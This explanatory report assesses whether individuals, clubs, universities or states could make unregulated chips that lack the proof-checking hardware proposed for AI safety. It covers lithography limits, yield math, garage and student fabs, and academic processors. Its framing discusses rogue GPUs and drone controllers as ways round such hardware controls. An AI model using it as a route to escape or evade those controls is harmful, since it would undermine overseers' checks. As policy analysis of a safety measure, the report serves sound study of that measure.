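# Feasibility of small-scale and clandestine semiconductor fabrication

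## What are unregulated chips, and how is a chip made?

Some proposals for making artificial intelligence safe would require chips to run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. An unregulated chip is a working chip that lacks this check, because someone made it without one, because someone reprogrammed a general-purpose part, or because the chip predates the requirement. The requirement is less effective if such chips are easy to get, which depends largely on who can make chips and how small or secret a fabrication plant can be.

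Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the idea in detail in *Provably safe systems*, where they propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification (a rule in exact mathematical terms) before allowing it. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, would then run only software that carries a proof that it complies. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and they cite a checker for one proof system that takes 300 lines of code. People would need to trust only the checker and the specification, not the AI that wrote the program. Nobody yet knows how to write a specification for something as loose as "don't harm humans", so they would begin with easier rules, such as requiring valid credentials for access to a computer. The same hardware could also give a program an expiry date, confine it to one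 location, or shut itself down if a regulator stopped sending it digital tokens.

All of these are properties of the chip. A compliant GPU will not start an AI model that has no proof attached, but a GPU without the checker will run the same file as it does today. The mathematical guarantee covers only hardware that contains the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro list "rogue GPU creation" among the things that physical security must prevent, along with rogue DNA synthesis and rogue robot attacks. They want provable contracts on the machines that make GPUs, so that no chip plant sells one without the checker. This would cover the plants a regulator knows about, but not someone who builds another plant or gets chips some other way.

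A second line of defense is to place a contract between a model and the software, machines or networks it acts on. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* acknowledges that people with free access to untracked computers can run and modify whatever models they want, but harm generally comes from what a model does in the world rather than from running it. On this view, a rogue data center matters less as long as every drone and laboratory instrument within its reach will act only when given a proof. The devices then become the weak point, because a drone with an unregulated chip will fly without a proof.

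### Two targets and three kinds of maker

Two very different kinds of chip are a concern. A *controller*, or microcontroller, is a small, cheap processor that runs a device, for example by reading a sensor, setting the speed of a motor, or opening a valve. An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of large AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro borrow an example that involves both, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Certified GPUs would not run the design program because it would lack a proof, and certified drone controllers would keep the drones on the ground.

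A single controller chip made with old technology can run a device. Arduinos, the small programmable boards popular with hobbyists, still use chips made on a 350-nanometer (nm) process, according to *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023). The industry's leaders were using that process in the mid-1990s.

Accelerators are at the other end of the industry. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) gives the example of Nvidia's H100, which combines a large GPU with five or six stacks of fast memory in a single package. It puts the number of AI chips used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000, and the number for a typical frontier model was rising at the time. Anyone who wants to train a large model on unregulated accelerators therefore has to make tens of thousands of chips that are each much harder to produce. The boundary isn't sharp, since people can train models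 on consumer graphics cards and run small models on phones, but frontier training happens on accelerators in data centers.

Makers of unregulated chips fall into three groups. An individual or a club can work in a garage or a college lab with secondhand tools, and a few hobbyists have made simple working chips this way. An organization, such as a company, a university or a criminal network, can hire engineers and spend millions, but it operates under some government's law. A state can spend billions, write its own law and keep inspectors out. China is the obvious example, where a domestic manufacturer began producing fairly advanced chips in volume in 2023.

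### From wafer to packaged chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on one piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon. Its basic part is the transistor, a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows. Chips are made in a plant called a fab.

Designers first lay out the circuit using a *process design kit*, the rules and component models for a particular fab. A mask shop then turns the layout into photomasks, which are glass plates that each carry the pattern for one layer and act as a stencil for light.

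The fab begins with a *wafer*, a polished disc cut from a single crystal of very pure silicon. Modern plants mostly use discs 300 mm across. The fab first covers the wafer with a thin film, often of silicon *oxide*, an insulator. It can grow the oxide by heating the silicon in oxygen or deposit it from a gas.

The next step is to apply *photoresist*, a coating that changes chemically when exposed to light. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes two types. Light makes positive resist easier to dissolve and negative resist harder to dissolve. Most chipmaking uses positive resist because it gives finer detail.

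*Exposure* is the step that sets how small the transistors can be. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the mask, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The machine prints the pattern across the wafer one patch at a time. A developing liquid then washes away the soluble resist and leaves a pattern of gaps.

*Etching* transfers that pattern into the film below. Reactive gases or a chemical bath eat away the film where the resist has gaps, while the remaining resist protects the rest.

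*Doping* makes silicon useful by changing how chosen areas of it carry current. Pure silicon conducts only moderately well, so an ion implanter fires charged atoms, such as boron or arsenic, into those areas. The fab then heats the wafer to repair the damage to the crystal and spread the impurities more evenly. Several rounds of this produce transistors. The MOS Technology 6502, for example, is a 1975 processor that went into many early home computers. Photographs of the chip in *Development of the MOS Technology 6502* (Sachs, 2022) show a strip of conducting silicon crossing a doped region, where it forms a gate.

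To wire the transistors, the fab adds *metal layers* with insulation between them, patterning each with the same resist, light and etching steps. In modern plants, a machine polishes the surface with a chemical slurry so that the next layer lies flat. The fab then adds a final protective coating with openings for the outside connections.

A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. *Testing* identifies the ones that work, and *packaging* gives them a protective case and metal contacts. Packaged chips go through another test at extreme temperatures and voltages. A controller is finished at this point. Packaging the H100 is itself a demanding process, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the GPU and its memory side by side on a larger piece of silicon that carries signals between them.

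Chips are hard to make safely at home because some steps run at about 1,000 °C and some use toxic gases, such as silane and arsine, that often react violently with the oxygen in air.

### How many rounds a chip needs

Each pass of coating, exposure and etching uses one mask to pattern one layer, so the number of masks roughly indicates how hard a chip is to make. The 6502, designed mostly with pencil and paper, needed seven masks and, by Sachs's count, roughly 50 process steps. It had about 4,500 transistors, and its narrowest gates were about 8.9 micrometers long.

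A more modern controller takes several times as many. The GF180MCU PDK's *Mask Layer Numbering*, part of a published design kit for a 180 nm microcontroller process, lists 33 masks, six of them optional. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers, and each has to line up with the ones beneath it to within nanometers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Some layers have finer patterns than others. TrendForce reports that Samsung uses the most advanced type of lithography for 20 mask layers in its 3 nm process and for somewhere in the high twenties in its 2 nm process.

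Each layer also needs cleaning, inspection, heating and polishing. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by the consultancy BCG and the American chipmakers' trade association SIA, reports that a wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps, which take about 12 weeks for an average product and up to 20 weeks for an advanced one.

Longer processes fail more often because errors compound. If a beginner carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, a 50-step process succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50), while a 1,000-step process succeeds about four times in 100,000. To succeed 60% of the time over 1,000 steps, the beginner would have to fail only about once in 2,000 steps.

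### The smallest feature that light can print

Lithography has a physical limit, and a short formula known as the Rayleigh criterion describes it:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the resist, the mask and how the light strikes the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical minimum.

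The best machines of the older type use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They shine it through a film of water, a method called immersion, which allows a numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives the highest as 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, which is close to the minimum, the resolution is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. At the minimum k1, it is about 36 nm. Finer patterns require several exposures per layer or a shorter wavelength.

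Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use light with a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm. At the same k1, an EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 prints features of about 11.5 nm, and the newest model, with an aperture of 0.55, prints features of about 7 nm.

Under this formula, controllers are much easier to print. An old machine with 365 nm light, a modest numerical aperture of 0.5 and an undemanding k1 of 0.5 prints features of 365 nm, roughly what an Arduino's chip requires.

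### Why big chips fail more often

Some of the chips on any wafer do not work. The share that work is called the *yield*, and dust is one of the main things that lower it. City air holds about 35 million particles of 500 nm or larger per cubic meter, according to BCG and SIA. Most chipmakers keep their cleanrooms to a standard that permits at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nm per cubic meter and none larger.

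The simplest model of yield treats defects as if they fell on the wafer at random, like raindrops, and assumes that a single hit kills a chip. If a chip has area A and the wafer has D defects per unit of area, the average chip receives A × D hits, and the chance of receiving none is

yield ≈ exp(−A × D)

In a good modern process with 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a controller of 10 square millimeters (0.1 cm²) has a yield of exp(−0.01), or 99%. An accelerator of 800 square millimeters, about as large as lithography machines can print in one piece, has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%.

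The gap is much wider in a dirtier plant. Motorola's 6800 processor of 1974 measured 29 square millimeters, and Sachs quotes an estimate that only about 20% of them worked, which by the formula implies about 5.5 defects per square centimeter. A fab with that defect density would still get a yield of around 57% on the small controller, but the chance that any given 800-square-millimeter accelerator worked would be less than one in a billion billion.

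Real plants do somewhat better with large chips than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves other parts of the wafer clean, and accelerator makers build in spare blocks so that they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. A crude plant could also make many small chips and wire them together, though the result would be slower and use more power. But high yield is hard to achieve even for the best firms. Grunewald and Phenicie note that Samsung's reported yield was 10 to 20% when it began mass production at 3 nm in 2022, compared with a reported 60 to 80% for TSMC's rival process.

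### Process nodes and the price of a fab

Terms such as "350 nm" and "3 nm" name a *process node*, a generation of chipmaking technology. The number once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, but it no longer corresponds to a real dimension. Grunewald and Phenicie suggest treating it like the 4G and 5G labels in mobile phones. In TSMC's N3E process, sold as 3 nm, the finest metal wires repeat every 23 nm, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If the wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, each is about 11.5 nm across, the same width the Rayleigh formula gives for a standard EUV machine.

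Node labels are still useful for ranking processes. N3E fits an estimated 216 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the 6502 had fewer than 230 per square millimeter. Old nodes also remain in use. According to BCG and SIA, only 2% of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2019 was below 10 nm and 38% was at 100 nm or above, so many ordinary plants make controller-class chips.

At the leading edge, TSMC is bringing its 2 nm generation into production at several fabs at once. It builds or converts nine fab phases (sections of a plant) a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

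There are few firm figures for what such a plant costs today. Compendium's *Semiconductor Processing* puts a new leading-edge fab with its tools at $20 billion to $40 billion. Compendium is an anonymous reference site and so a weak source, but the range is believable because BCG and SIA already put an advanced logic fab at about $20 billion in 2021. *Nanomodular Electronics* roughly estimates that a new 180 nm fab costs around $100 million. That estimate is for a commercial plant, which is far more than anyone needs to make a handful of controllers. One EUV machine of the newest type costs roughly $380 million, more than three such 180 nm plants.

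## What can one person or a student club make?

Amateurs have made working transistors and very small circuits, but nobody working at home or in a student club has yet shown a processor. The best-documented amateur is Sam Zeloof, who built a chip lab in his parents' New Jersey garage while in high school. After finishing his second chip in 2021, Zeloof wrote in *Second IC* that it is possible to make "really good transistors with impure chemicals, no cleanroom, and homemade equipment", but that yield and repeatability suffer. Those two problems are the main obstacle to progressing from his chips to a useful controller.

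### Sam Zeloof's garage fab

Zeloof told IEEE Spectrum that he learned from old books and patents because newer books describe processes that need very expensive equipment, in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *High school student built chip fab in his garage* (2017). He bought much of his equipment online in various states of repair. According to Hackaday, by 2018 he had a furnace, a high-vacuum chamber, a chemistry bench, and optical and electron microscopes, most of it bought cheaply on eBay. The electron microscope was broken when a friend found it, and getting it to work took $1,000 and a lot of time, according to PC Perspective's *At 22 Sam Zeloof Has Hand Built A 1200 Transistor Chip* (2022).

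For lithography he built a *stepper*, a machine that exposes a wafer one patch at a time, from an old Nikon microscope and a digital projector. In place of a photomask, the projector displays the circuit pattern in ultraviolet light, and the microscope's optics shrink that image onto the photoresist. This is a form of maskless lithography, so he could try a new design without making a new photomask.

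Many of his chemicals were household products. Rust stain remover contains hydrofluoric acid, which etches silicon oxide, and roach killer contains boric acid, a source of boron for doping. He had no ion implanter, so he doped the silicon by heating it in the furnace next to a source of the impurity. Photoresist was the only major chemical he found hard to get, because suppliers would not ship it to a home address. He spent about two weeks trying to make his own and describes that project as incomplete.

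His first chip, the Z1 of 2018, was an amplifier with six transistors. Making it took four masks, 66 steps and about 12 hours. The gates were about 175 micrometers (µm) long, roughly 20 times the length of the 6502's narrowest gates. On a good day, up to 80% of the devices worked. Transistors made on the same day behaved very differently from one another, and some produced random jumps in the signal, a fault that purer materials have almost eliminated from commercial chips. He wired the transistors into a ring oscillator, a loop of switches that is a standard test of a new process, and it ran at about 5 kilohertz. By 2019 he had shortened the gate to about 4.5 µm.

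The Z1's aluminum gates needed more than 10 volts to switch, so a circuit ran on one or two 9-volt batteries. For the Z2, in 2021, he changed to gates of *polysilicon*, silicon made of many small crystals. The new transistors had 10 µm gates and switched at 1.1 volts, low enough to work with ordinary 3.3-volt electronics. They switched in under 10 nanoseconds and leaked less than a billionth of an ampere when off.

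Part of this improvement came from a commercial fab, which made the two most difficult layers of the transistors Zeloof built at home. Depositing polysilicon normally requires toxic silane gas, so he bought wafers already coated with polysilicon and, beneath it, the thin oxide that insulates the gate. He calls that oxide the most fragile layer in the process. He paid $45 on eBay for 25 of these wafers.

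### The "1,200-transistor chip"

The Z2 has 100 transistors, but press reports often describe it as having 1,200. Tom's Hardware's *DIY Silicon* (2021) reports "1200 transistors on a single chip" and compares the Z2 to Intel's first processor, the 4004. Knight's *This college student made his own processor in a home garage* gives the correct count but calls the chip a processor in its headline.

Each Z2 is a ten-by-ten grid of transistors that Zeloof drew in Photoshop to test his process, and it does not compute anything. The Hackster article *Etching PCBs* explains that the pattern repeats this grid twelve times, which gives the total of 1,200. Zeloof probably encouraged the confusion by noting that the 4004 has 2,200 transistors (Knight gives 2,300) and that he had now made 1,200 on one piece of silicon. A processor's transistors must all work together, but the twelve grids are not connected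 to each other.

The comparison is unfair to the Z2 in one respect because, as a reader points out in a comment preserved in downes.ca's *Homemade 1000+ transistor array chip*, the 4004 used an older type of transistor that needed a 15-volt supply. Zeloof's individual transistors were arguably better than Intel's, but he could not make 2,300 good ones on one chip.

### How far the Z2 is from a working processor

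Zeloof had one fully working array among the twelve he had made, according to Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Integrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021). Suppose that each transistor works with the same probability p and that faults are independent. Then an array of 100 works with probability p^100, and

p^100 = 1/12, so p = (1/12)^(1/100) ≈ 0.975

Each of Zeloof's transistors therefore has about a 97.5% chance of working. A 4004 has 2,300 transistors, equivalent to 23 of his arrays, and all of them must work. If one array in 12 is perfect, the chance of that is (1/12)^23, or about one in 10^25.

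The table shows how the odds change as the fault rate falls, under the same assumption. The last column is for a chip the size of the 6502, which is a better guide to what a simple controller needs.

| Share of transistors that fail | Array of 100 works | 4004 (2,300) works | 6502 (4,500) works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 (roughly the Z2) | 8% | about 1 in 10^25 | less than 1 in 10^48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
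| 1 in 3,300 | 97% | 50% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 79% | 64% |

An amateur would have to cut the fault rate to about one in 1,000, 25 times better than the Z2's, for one in ten 4004s to work. For half to work, the rate would have to be one in 3,300, about 80 times better than the Z2's.

But the faults were almost certainly not independent. Zeloof later reported on 15 chips. At least one worked completely, and at least two had about 80% of their transistors working. With independent faults at the rate above, a typical array would have two or three bad transistors, and the chance of 20 or more would be below one in a trillion. Something must have damaged many transistors at once, such as a badly aligned layer or a dirty patch. Neighboring transistors in the Z2 also share terminals, so a single fault can disable several.

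Clustered defects make large chips easier to produce than the formula suggests, as they do in commercial plants. In the extreme case, where every region of a wafer is either all good or all bad, a 4004 could work as often as one time in twelve. The true figure lies between that and one in 10^25, and Zeloof's data are too sparse to narrow that range. A processor also has wires and contacts that the Z2 lacks, and those can fail too. One success in twelve is a small sample, but even if the real share of perfect arrays were 38%, about the highest rate consistent with the result, independent faults would still leave the odds of a working 4004 at one in several billion.

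An amateur who wants to make a simple processor needs cleaner and more consistent work more than finer lithography. In a teaching lab with proper equipment at Carleton University in Canada, over 80% of student circuits usually work at the large feature size of 5 µm.

### Carnegie Mellon's Hacker Fab

Zeloof later studied at Carnegie Mellon University, where students started the Hacker Fab project in 2023 to make this kind of work easier to copy. They design cheap versions of chipmaking tools and publish the plans. According to ECEDHA's *Hacker Fab*, a webinar notice from an association of engineering department heads, the students turned an empty room into a fab that made working transistors in one semester.

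In *Hacker Fab*, a talk at a users' conference, Bourcart and Hakim (2023) reported that the lab had cost $70,000 by late 2023. It took up 600 square feet and drew 4.5 kilowatts, about as much as three electric space heaters. Making a device took just under ten hours, including about four hours of active work. The longest single step, depositing the metal, took five hours. They also warned that the next Hacker Fab's chips would not work the first time, because some settings matter in ways nobody notices until another group tries to repeat the process.

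The project's main achievement is a stepper that costs about $3,000 in parts. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) describes how it works. In a commercial projector board, a chip covered in tiny tilting mirrors forms an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The students replace the projector's blue light with a 410 nm near-ultraviolet one and send the image through a microscope objective onto the chip being patterned. Each exposure takes eight seconds and covers 1.04 by 0.58 millimeters.

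The Rayleigh formula gives a way to check the resolution. With a numerical aperture of 0.25 and the k1 of 0.61 that the designers use,

0.61 × 410 nm / 0.25 ≈ 1,000 nm, or 1 µm

The abstract claims a resolution of under 2 µm, but the measured resolution is 2 µm, about twice what the formula predicts. That corresponds to a k1 of 1.22, far above the physical minimum. Each projector pixel covers only about 0.54 µm on the chip, so pixel size isn't the limit. Better resist, focus and optics could therefore improve the resolution somewhat without a new light source.

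Positioning is a bigger weakness. The stage that moves the chip is a small robot with three motors, brass rods and steel balls. Gonzalez and colleagues tested it with 652 moves. It clearly made moves as small as 1 µm, and when it repeated a move it ended up within a few hundred nanometers of the same place. But on moves of 50 µm or more, the distance it traveled was wrong by roughly 2 to 9%. Over 250 µm, the error is 5 to 22 µm, several times the size of the features. The error is repeatable, so calibration should reduce it, though the team has not tried this yet. For now, the software uses a camera to find marks on the chip and corrects the position from those. This aligns one layer with another to about 5 µm, compared with 0.5 µm for a commercial machine that costs at least $100,000.

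The students have used this stepper to make hundreds of devices, including *NMOS* transistors (which carry current with electrons) with gates as short as 5 µm. They hope to move on to CMOS, the combination of two transistor types used in nearly all modern chips.

A complete processor would need many exposures joined edge to edge. At the 6502's density, one exposure has room for fewer than 140 transistors, so a copy of that chip would take more than 30 exposures for each of its seven masks. Each exposure would have to meet its neighbors and line up with the layer below. The stepper's software can already join exposures automatically within a single layer, but its designers list joining them across several layers as work still to do.

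### Clubs and hobbyists elsewhere

Students at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of California, Irvine have built copies of the stepper, but copying the rest of the process has gone more slowly. Waterloo Hacker Fab's *W25 Hacker Fab Kick-Off* reports that by early 2025 the Waterloo club had developed a stepper, a furnace and a metal-deposition chamber but had yet to make transistors, which it would "(hopefully)" do that term. The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo Hacker Fab* gives the club's goal as making a transistor with a 10 µm gate in 24 hours. Zeloof was making transistors with gates of about that size in 2021.

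A club at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay started in August 2025 and printed its first micrometer-scale patterns that December. HackerFab IITB's *India's first student-built semiconductor fab* reports features of 1 µm, finer than Carnegie Mellon's, but lists the furnace and the metal-deposition tool as still planned. The news aggregator Backlist's *IIT Bombay undergrads are building a semiconductor fab from scratch* reports that the students were close to their first complete transistor by mid-2026, but it is a weak source for that claim. At the University of Illinois, Illinois MicroTech's *HackerFab* records a first projected pattern in spring 2025 and "continued process development" a year later, but no transistors. CWRU Hacker Fab, at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, is still building its stepper with $2,500 of funding.

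A motivated club can print a pattern within months, but then spends a year or more on everything else. At this scale, lithography seems to be one of the easier steps to copy, even though it gets most of the attention in discussions of chip controls.

In 2026 a hobbyist who calls himself Dr. Semiconductor made computer memory in a cleanroom he had built in a garden shed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom*. The array has 20 cells, each with one transistor and one capacitor to hold the charge, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*. Commercial memory chips can have billions of cells. His cells lose their charge within a couple of milliseconds, while ordinary memory holds it for about 64 milliseconds, according to Gizmodo's *Watch a guy fabricate functioning micron-scale RAM cells in his garden shed*. The result is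 still useful because a processor needs somewhere to store data.

### Zeloof's company

In 2022 Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi, which changed its name to Fab2 in July 2026. It is an investor-backed company rather than an amateur project, but it shows where the garage methods could lead. It builds its own pumps, valves, vacuum chambers and lithography tools, and it wants to mass-produce small fabs that make prototype chips in hours. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports a $15 million funding round in 2023, led by the OpenAI Startup Fund. The company had about 84 employees in May 2026, and Built In's *Fab2* lists 105.

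Its machines write patterns with an electron beam, which can draw very fine lines but works slowly. Tom's Hardware notes that one step on a small chip can take far longer than an EUV machine needs for a whole 300 mm wafer, so the method suits prototypes and small batches. The same article credits Zeloof with making features of roughly 300 nm as a teenager. The shortest transistor gate listed on his own site is about 4.5 µm, and a fine line in photoresist is much easier to make than a transistor of the same size.

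Fab2's size is in some doubt. The company says it has a 120,000-square-foot headquarters and fab in Austin and a 30,000-square-foot factory in nearby Lockhart. The Austin American-Statesman found no state record of an Austin site that large, according to a Taiwanese summary of its reporting, 商傳媒's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026). The newspaper found a two-phase, $3.9 million warehouse conversion covering about 13,600 square feet, and Lockhart's economic development director said that Fab2 had no plant there. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists one project under the name "Atomic Semi 1.0", a $1.5 million renovation that turns 6,000 square feet of offices into research space. A mass-produced small fab would change who can make chips, but Fab2 does not appear close to selling one.

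### What amateurs have not shown

As of late 2026, the largest circuit made in a garage or by a club is still an array of about 100 transistors, and no amateur has made a processor. Even a very basic processor needs a couple of thousand transistors that all work and switch at similar voltages.

Amateurs also haven't shown chips with many layers of metal wiring. The Z1 had a single layer of aluminum, and Hacker Fab's published process uses aluminum for contact pads. Early processors such as the 6502 had only one metal layer, so this limit doesn't rule out a primitive controller. Modern controllers use several layers, with thousands of tiny connections running through the insulation between them. Zeloof used hard-baked photoresist as the insulation on the Z2.

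Repeatable yield is the most important gap, and the hardest to judge from outside. Zeloof wrote that he had no proper yield data, partly because he had to test each chip by hand. Gonzalez and colleagues call their transistor process reliable but do not report what share of the transistors work. A club that got its fault rate down to one in several thousand could probably make a slow 1970s-style processor, and no physical limit prevents it.

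Even with perfect yield, one person or a student club could not make an accelerator, because they could not fit enough transistors on a chip. Scaled to a 5 µm gate, the 6502's layout would fit roughly 700 transistors into a square millimeter, about 300,000 times fewer than TSMC's N3E process.

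## Could university and shared cleanrooms produce useful chips?

University labs have made working processors with thousands of transistors, well beyond anything from a garage or a student club. But these are very slow research samples. One of the most advanced, from Fudan University in Shanghai, runs at a thousandth of the 6502's clock speed. A lab that devoted itself to one old silicon process could probably make hundreds or thousands of simple controllers, but no academic lab could make AI accelerators.

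### What a shared cleanroom contains

The University of Illinois runs a fairly typical university cleanroom. Its Materials Research Laboratory's *Micro/Nano Fabrication and Cleanroom* describes a main room of 1,400 square feet and a second of 500 square feet, together about the size of a family house. Both are class 100, which allows 100 particles of 500 nm or larger per cubic foot, or about 3,500 per cubic meter. That is 10,000 times cleaner than city air, though the best commercial cleanrooms are cleaner.

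The lab has tools for nearly every step from bare wafer to packaged chip, including furnaces, plasma etchers, machines that deposit metals and insulators, a saw for cutting wafers into dies, and bonders that attach the wires. An electron-beam writer draws lines 20 nm wide. For coarser work, a maskless writer uses an array of tiny mirrors, like Hacker Fab's stepper, and exposes a 200 mm × 200 mm area with 1 µm features in 36 minutes. The equipment list has no ion implanter, so users would have to dope silicon in a furnace, as Zeloof did, or send their wafers out for implantation.

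Researchers from other universities and companies can also use the lab. Staff train them during business hours, but the lab is open around the clock. Shared labs usually charge by the hour. Rates at US universities typically run from tens of dollars for a simple tool to a few hundred for an electron-beam writer, and companies pay more than academics.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has long funded national networks of such labs. NSF's *National Nanotechnology Coordinated Infrastructure (NNCI)* describes an earlier network that opened university tools to researchers from academia, companies and government. The NNCI then ran from 2015 to 2025 and served over 15,000 users a year, according to Cummings (2026), *NSF Commits $100M to Build 16 Open-Access Quantum and Nano Research Sites*. This source is a software vendor's news page, so it is only a rough guide.

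Its successor will support up to 16 sites over five years with up to $100 million, according to the National Quantum Initiative's *NSF launches $100M National Quantum and Nanotechnology Research Infrastructure program*. The full $100 million is about a quarter of the price of one of the newest EUV machines. Proposals were due in May 2026, and NSF does not appear to have announced the winners.

### Processors from research labs

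The largest processor of this kind is still RV16X-NANO, which a group at MIT completed in 2019. Its transistors use carbon nanotubes, cylinders one or two nanometers across, instead of silicon. Lau (2022), in *A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems*, reports that it has more than 14,000 transistors and five metal layers, and was made on a 150 mm wafer. It handles 16 bits at a time and runs ordinary compiled programs. The same group's 2013 processor had 178 transistors.

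More recent projects use two-dimensional materials, sheets only a few atoms thick. Fudan's 2025 processor, RV32-WUJI, has 5,900 transistors made of one such material, molybdenum disulfide. The part of each transistor that carries the current is 3 µm long. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that the team ran the chip at 1 kilohertz to add 1946 and 25. The chip works on 32-bit numbers but processes only one bit per clock cycle, so an addition takes 32 cycles and it can do about 30 of them a second. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that a signal needs up to 171 microseconds to cross the longest chain of logic, which would allow nearly 6 kilohertz. That might be fast enough for a thermostat or a slow valve, but not for a drone, which has to correct its balance hundreds of times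 a second.

Penn State's *World's first 2D, non-silicon computer developed* describes another machine from 2025, with more than 1,000 transistors of each of the two types that CMOS needs. It runs at up to 25 kilohertz but has only one instruction, a kind of subtraction. In 2026 Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei presented MAGIC-1000, a 4-bit processor with eight instructions and over 1,400 transistors. Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing* puts its density at 9,336 transistors per square millimeter, about 40 times that of the 6502. MAGIC-1000 stores its working data on the chip, whereas earlier computers made from two-dimensional materials relied on external memory.

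Labs have also made small amounts of memory. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a block of 6,144 transistors, enough to store 128 bytes at the usual six transistors per bit.

The closest thing to an AI accelerator from an academic lab is a chip that the Swiss university EPFL presented in 2023. *A large-scale integrated vector–matrix multiplication processor based on monolayer molybdenum disulfide memories* describes a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 transistors, each of which stores a number and multiplies by it. Running a large AI model consists mostly of this kind of multiplication. But a fairly small language model has about a billion such numbers, so it would fill about a million of these grids.

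None of these projects used ordinary silicon for its transistors, so a university could probably make more capable chips than these. Researchers build processors from new materials because the result is worth publishing, and those who just want a silicon chip usually order one from a commercial fab. The University of California, Berkeley, ran its own silicon process for many years and by the mid-2000s had brought it down to 350 nm, the same node as the Arduino's chip.

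### How many of the chips work

Fudan's team found that 99.92% of its transistors worked. That sounds excellent, but only 7% of its 64-bit registers did, each a circuit of 1,152 transistors. If faults are independent, a register yield of 7% implies

p^1152 = 0.07, so p ≈ 0.9977

or about one fault for every 430 transistors. This is ten times better than Zeloof's Z2. It is worse than the team's figure for single transistors, perhaps because a register also has wiring that can fail.

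At the register's fault rate, the chance that all 5,900 transistors in a processor work is about one in 800,000. At the single-transistor rate, it is about one in 110. Each wafer holds 24 processors and the team got at least one to work, so presumably either the true chance is closer to one in 110 or the faults cluster. The team blames the faults on the grade of its cleanroom and the stability of its tools.

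Other groups have had similar trouble. The first processor made of molybdenum disulfide, in 2017, had 115 transistors. Nearly 80% of its separate modules worked, but only a few percent of the whole chips did, according to Trakarnvanich and colleagues. A later team went through about 130 batches to make a processor of 120 transistors. By then, 96.5% of its arithmetic units worked, but only 79.5% of its control units and 61.5% of its latches, which each store one bit. At those rates, 47% of chips with just one of each would work, and the share would be lower for a processor because it needs several latches.

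### Help from commercial suppliers

Academic labs often leave some of the hardest steps to industry, as Zeloof did when he bought wafers with the gate layers already on them. Fudan University bought most of its coated wafers from a company in Shenzhen. The university also made a flash memory chip in 2025, which its *Breakthrough in 2D flash chip achieved* (2025) describes as combining the lab's own memory cells with mature silicon circuits. Trakarnvanich and colleagues specify that the silicon part was commercial and report a yield of 94%.

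MIT's nanotube project also had industrial partners. Tom's Hardware's *MIT Engineers Build 15,000-Transistor Carbon Nanotube RISC-V Chip* credits part of the work to engineers at the chipmaker Analog Devices and later at SkyWater, a contract manufacturer. Lau tested the transistors' reliability at a commercial plant.

### Why fine lines are not enough

A lab that can draw a 20 nm line cannot necessarily make a 20 nm transistor, let alone thousands that match. Even the leading firms find this hard with new materials. In June 2026 the Belgian research center imec, working with ASML and TSMC, used EUV and standard production tools to make two-dimensional transistors with 28 nm gates. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports that 94% of them worked. At that rate, if faults are independent, a circuit of 100 such transistors would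 work about once in 500 tries. A lab that wants whole circuits does better with transistors as large as Fudan's. Electron beams are also far too slow for making chips in quantity.

Shared tools contaminate wafers. Gold, copper and iron atoms move quickly through hot silicon and leave defects that trap charge, so silicon fabs take strict precautions to keep them away from the transistors. The Illinois lab serves many kinds of research, and its users deposit all three metals. A chip project there would need its own furnace tubes and etching chambers, or would have to accept that metal left by earlier users would spoil some of its wafers.

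Much of the work is also manual. On one of the Illinois lab's mask aligners, which takes samples up to three inches across, the user lines up each layer by turning screws while looking through a microscope. The lab lists "operator technique" among the factors that determine the resolution. Each additional metal layer adds more chances for operator error. WUJI has four connection layers and RV16X-NANO has five. That is plenty for a controller, but an accelerator has well over ten.

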